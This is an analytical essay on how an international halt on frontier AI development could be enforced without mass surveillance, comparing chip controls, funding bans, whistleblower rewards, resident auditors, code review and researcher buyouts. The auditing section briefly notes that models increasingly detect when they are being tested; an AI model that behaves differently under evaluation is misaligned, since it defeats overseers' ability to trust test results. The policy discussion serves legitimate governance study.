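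An incomplete ban could also be useful. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, guesses that a total stop might delay AI by a few decades. When he tried drastic limits on computing power in a public forecasting model, he could move its date for transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at most. He also observes that California has almost stopped house building without a police state. Ordinary obstacles can evidently achieve a lot, though house building is easier for inspectors to detect than AI research.

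Alexander thinks it is silly to worry that a halt would produce a world dictatorship, because voters would abandon the halt once it interfered with their laptops. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* also predicts weak enforcement, with companies and universities simply certifying their own compliance and violations almost impossible to detect without a whistleblower. If these critics are right, a ban is more likely to go unenforced than to produce a dictatorship, which would spare civil liberties but would not stop the research.

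### How the replies weaken over decades

Some supporters of a halt would enforce it by controlling chips. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments can stop AI by targeting them. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than chips, so better algorithms would gradually weaken such controls.

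Chips also get cheaper. According to Belrose, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. The table continues that trend and is based on the assumption that a ban slows algorithmic progress to a tenth of its present pace, so that training efficiency triples once a decade instead of once a year.

| Years into the halt | Price of hardware as fast as 16 H100s | Gain in training efficiency | Fall in hardware cost for the same result |
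|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | None | None |
| 10 | $31,000 | 3-fold | 48-fold |
| 20 | $2,000 | 9-fold | 2,300-fold |
| 30 | $120 | 27-fold | 110,000-fold |

After 20 years, a machine at the draft treaty's registration limit would cost about as much as a good laptop. Researchers would still have to show that their ideas work at scale, but many more of them could afford to do so unnoticed.

Most of this change comes from better chips, which the draft is also meant to prevent. If hardware also improved at a tenth of its old pace, the cost would fall only about 60-fold in 30 years. Enforcing the limits on chips would be much less intrusive than watching programmers, because only a handful of companies make advanced chips or the software for designing them. Strict limits on chip development could therefore remove much of the later pressure on governments to monitor home computers.

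AI systems that do research make it harder to restrict AI research without mass surveillance. Scher explains that a violator now needs both experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI can do the experts' work. The small number of people with the skill, and the fact that most of them obey the law, would then matter much less. Scher suggests preventing new models from becoming good at AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data, and stopping capable models from spreading. Neither measure would remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

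Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments need to call a halt before anyone trains a system that can substantially automate AI development, because controlling what finished models do would require "more invasive measures". Claude's growing share of the research at Anthropic suggests that such a system is close or already exists. The surveillance-state argument is therefore fairly weak against a five-year halt and much stronger against a 30-year one.

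### Whom mass surveillance would miss

Even total surveillance would not catch a government that broke the treaty, because that government would run the surveillance in its own territory. Bostrom similarly argues that perfect control of citizens would not remove dangers that come from states, and he thinks those dangers call for an international authority that can make governments comply.

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company that generally obeys the law, and a rogue academic or other researcher with few resources. The authorities already know who the companies are, so they don't have to search the population for them. Mass surveillance would mainly help to find the independent researchers, whom Scher expects to progress slowly, if at all, unless they discover a new approach. So for the first years of a halt, people under mass surveillance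 would lose a great deal of liberty so that the state could catch the least capable violators. Several less intrusive measures could deal with the others.

### Ending the funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American research output fell 35 to 40% below the level expected without the policy, mainly in the first two years or so. Output then recovered, mostly thanks to elite universities and to Americans working with foreign partners.

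A funding ban is cheap and doesn't require anyone to read private messages. But withdrawing public money, as the American government did for dangerous biology research in 2026, would hardly affect AI companies that pay for their own research. Governments would also have to forbid private investment in restricted work. That could be quite effective against frontier projects, which need billions of dollars from investors who keep financial records, but it would do little to stop someone experimenting on a computer they already own.

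### Rewarding whistleblowers

Scher's proposal is modelled on a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. The commission gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales found some evidence that rewards work in a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law often entitles them to a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries, though health care may differ in other ways.

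A secret AI laboratory might never pay a fine, so a reward for reporting it would have to come from public funds. In 2025 California passed a law that protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it does not offer them a reward.

The record of detecting secret state projects is less encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this but had little firm evidence until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. A secret AI project could be much smaller, with fewer people who might reveal it.

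### Auditing companies and reviewing code

Auditors can inspect a company's records and machines without monitoring its employees' private lives. Scher would place full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Such inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid. The corrosion had continued for years while inspectors were stationed there.

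A cheaper addition is to have at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that the company is doing no restricted research. Anyone who signed a false statement could face prosecution. Scher thinks this would fail against a highly competent adversary, but the statements would make it harder for an ordinary company's managers to hide a project from their own staff.

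Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary and does not restrict research, so it will not test whether auditors can enforce a halt. But auditors who already knew the companies could start work faster if governments later agreed on a halt.

On registered clusters, software could review the code before a large training run and check that every method in it was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. It could report a suspected violation without showing inspectors the company's other secrets. This would also catch people who had developed a method elsewhere and brought it to a large cluster. Inspectors would have to confirm that the code the software reviewed was the code that ran. Nobody has yet tried such a system under a treaty.

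Auditors could also test finished models for improvements that the company cannot explain. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so Scher would treat a surprising result only as a reason to investigate.

### Paying researchers to change fields

The International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, with money from the United States, the European Union, Japan and others. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Their answers may differ from what they would have done.

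These payments did not always reach the right people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office found that more than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed from a similar American programme did not claim any experience with weapons. An AI scheme would need a better list of whom to pay, which company employment records could supply.

It would also cost much more per person, because Soviet scientists' pay had collapsed, while AI specialists are among the best-paid employees in the world. Paying 5,000 company researchers $300,000 a year would cost $1.5 billion annually, far less than a large AI data centre costs. The money could support medical AI or other work that the halt allows. It probably would not persuade someone who continued restricted research out of conviction.

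### Which tools suit which violators

The table gives rough judgements about how well each tool would work against Scher's three kinds of violator.

| Tool | Law-abiding company | Independent academic | Secret state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending funding | Strong, if it covers private investment | Moderate, until other money appears | None |
| Rewarding whistleblowers | Strong | Weak, because few others know | Moderate, but may take years |
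| Resident auditors | Strong | None | None |
| Code review on registered clusters | Strong | Useful once the work needs scale | Useful only if the project uses those clusters |
| Paying people to change fields | Useful for staff who lose their jobs | Moderate | Weak, but leaves fewer recruits |

Restrictions on companies are easy to enforce without watching the public. To find a secret state project, governments would also need their intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres, which Scher considers the hardest problem. That search can concentrate on chips, electricity and the few experts such a project would need. The main gap is academics working alone, which is tolerable while small computers can do little but widens as those computers improve.

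### Would a halt be less authoritarian than no halt?

Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty carries less authoritarian risk than unrestricted development, noting that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting any new powers by sharing control among countries, defining each power narrowly and making its use transparent.

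Their comparison depends on someone building a superintelligence that obeys its owners, yet they believe AI developers are not on track to build one. On their own view, unrestricted development is more likely to lead to extinction than to dictatorship, and extinction is a better argument for the treaty. A halt would also leave existing AI in use, including systems that can read messages and watch cameras more cheaply than any police force could. Carlsmith, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI, worries that many kinds of international restraint would themselves concentrate power.

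The claim is most plausible for a halt that relies on chip controls and company audits. It becomes much less plausible if governments have to inspect home computers 20 years later to maintain the halt.

### Research that makes AI safe

A ban on research might also stop the safety work that a halt is meant to allow time for. Belrose argues that research on controlling AI is almost inseparable from research on improving it, and that safety researchers need powerful models to test their ideas. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, these researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, and Belrose thinks most of their theories proved of little use. Belrose adds that MIRI, which later published the draft treaty, has admitted that its research from that period failed.

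This objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, when Belrose feared that a pause would leave researchers with nothing better than GPT-4. Researchers now have much stronger models, and the draft would let them keep studying these. But they could not test whether a safety method still worked on a more capable model, which is often what they most need to know.

Scher and colleagues reply that building more capable systems to help with safety research would be an irresponsible gamble, because those systems might be uncontrollable. Carlsmith would prefer arrangements that allow safety research to continue, and allow further development once it is safe enough. He expects these to be hard to set up internationally unless countries share their algorithms.

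One of the draft's suggested conditions for ending the halt is a strong safety field with years of demonstrated success. If the ban kept researchers from achieving that success, the halt would last longer, and the case for mass surveillance would grow stronger as chips became cheaper.
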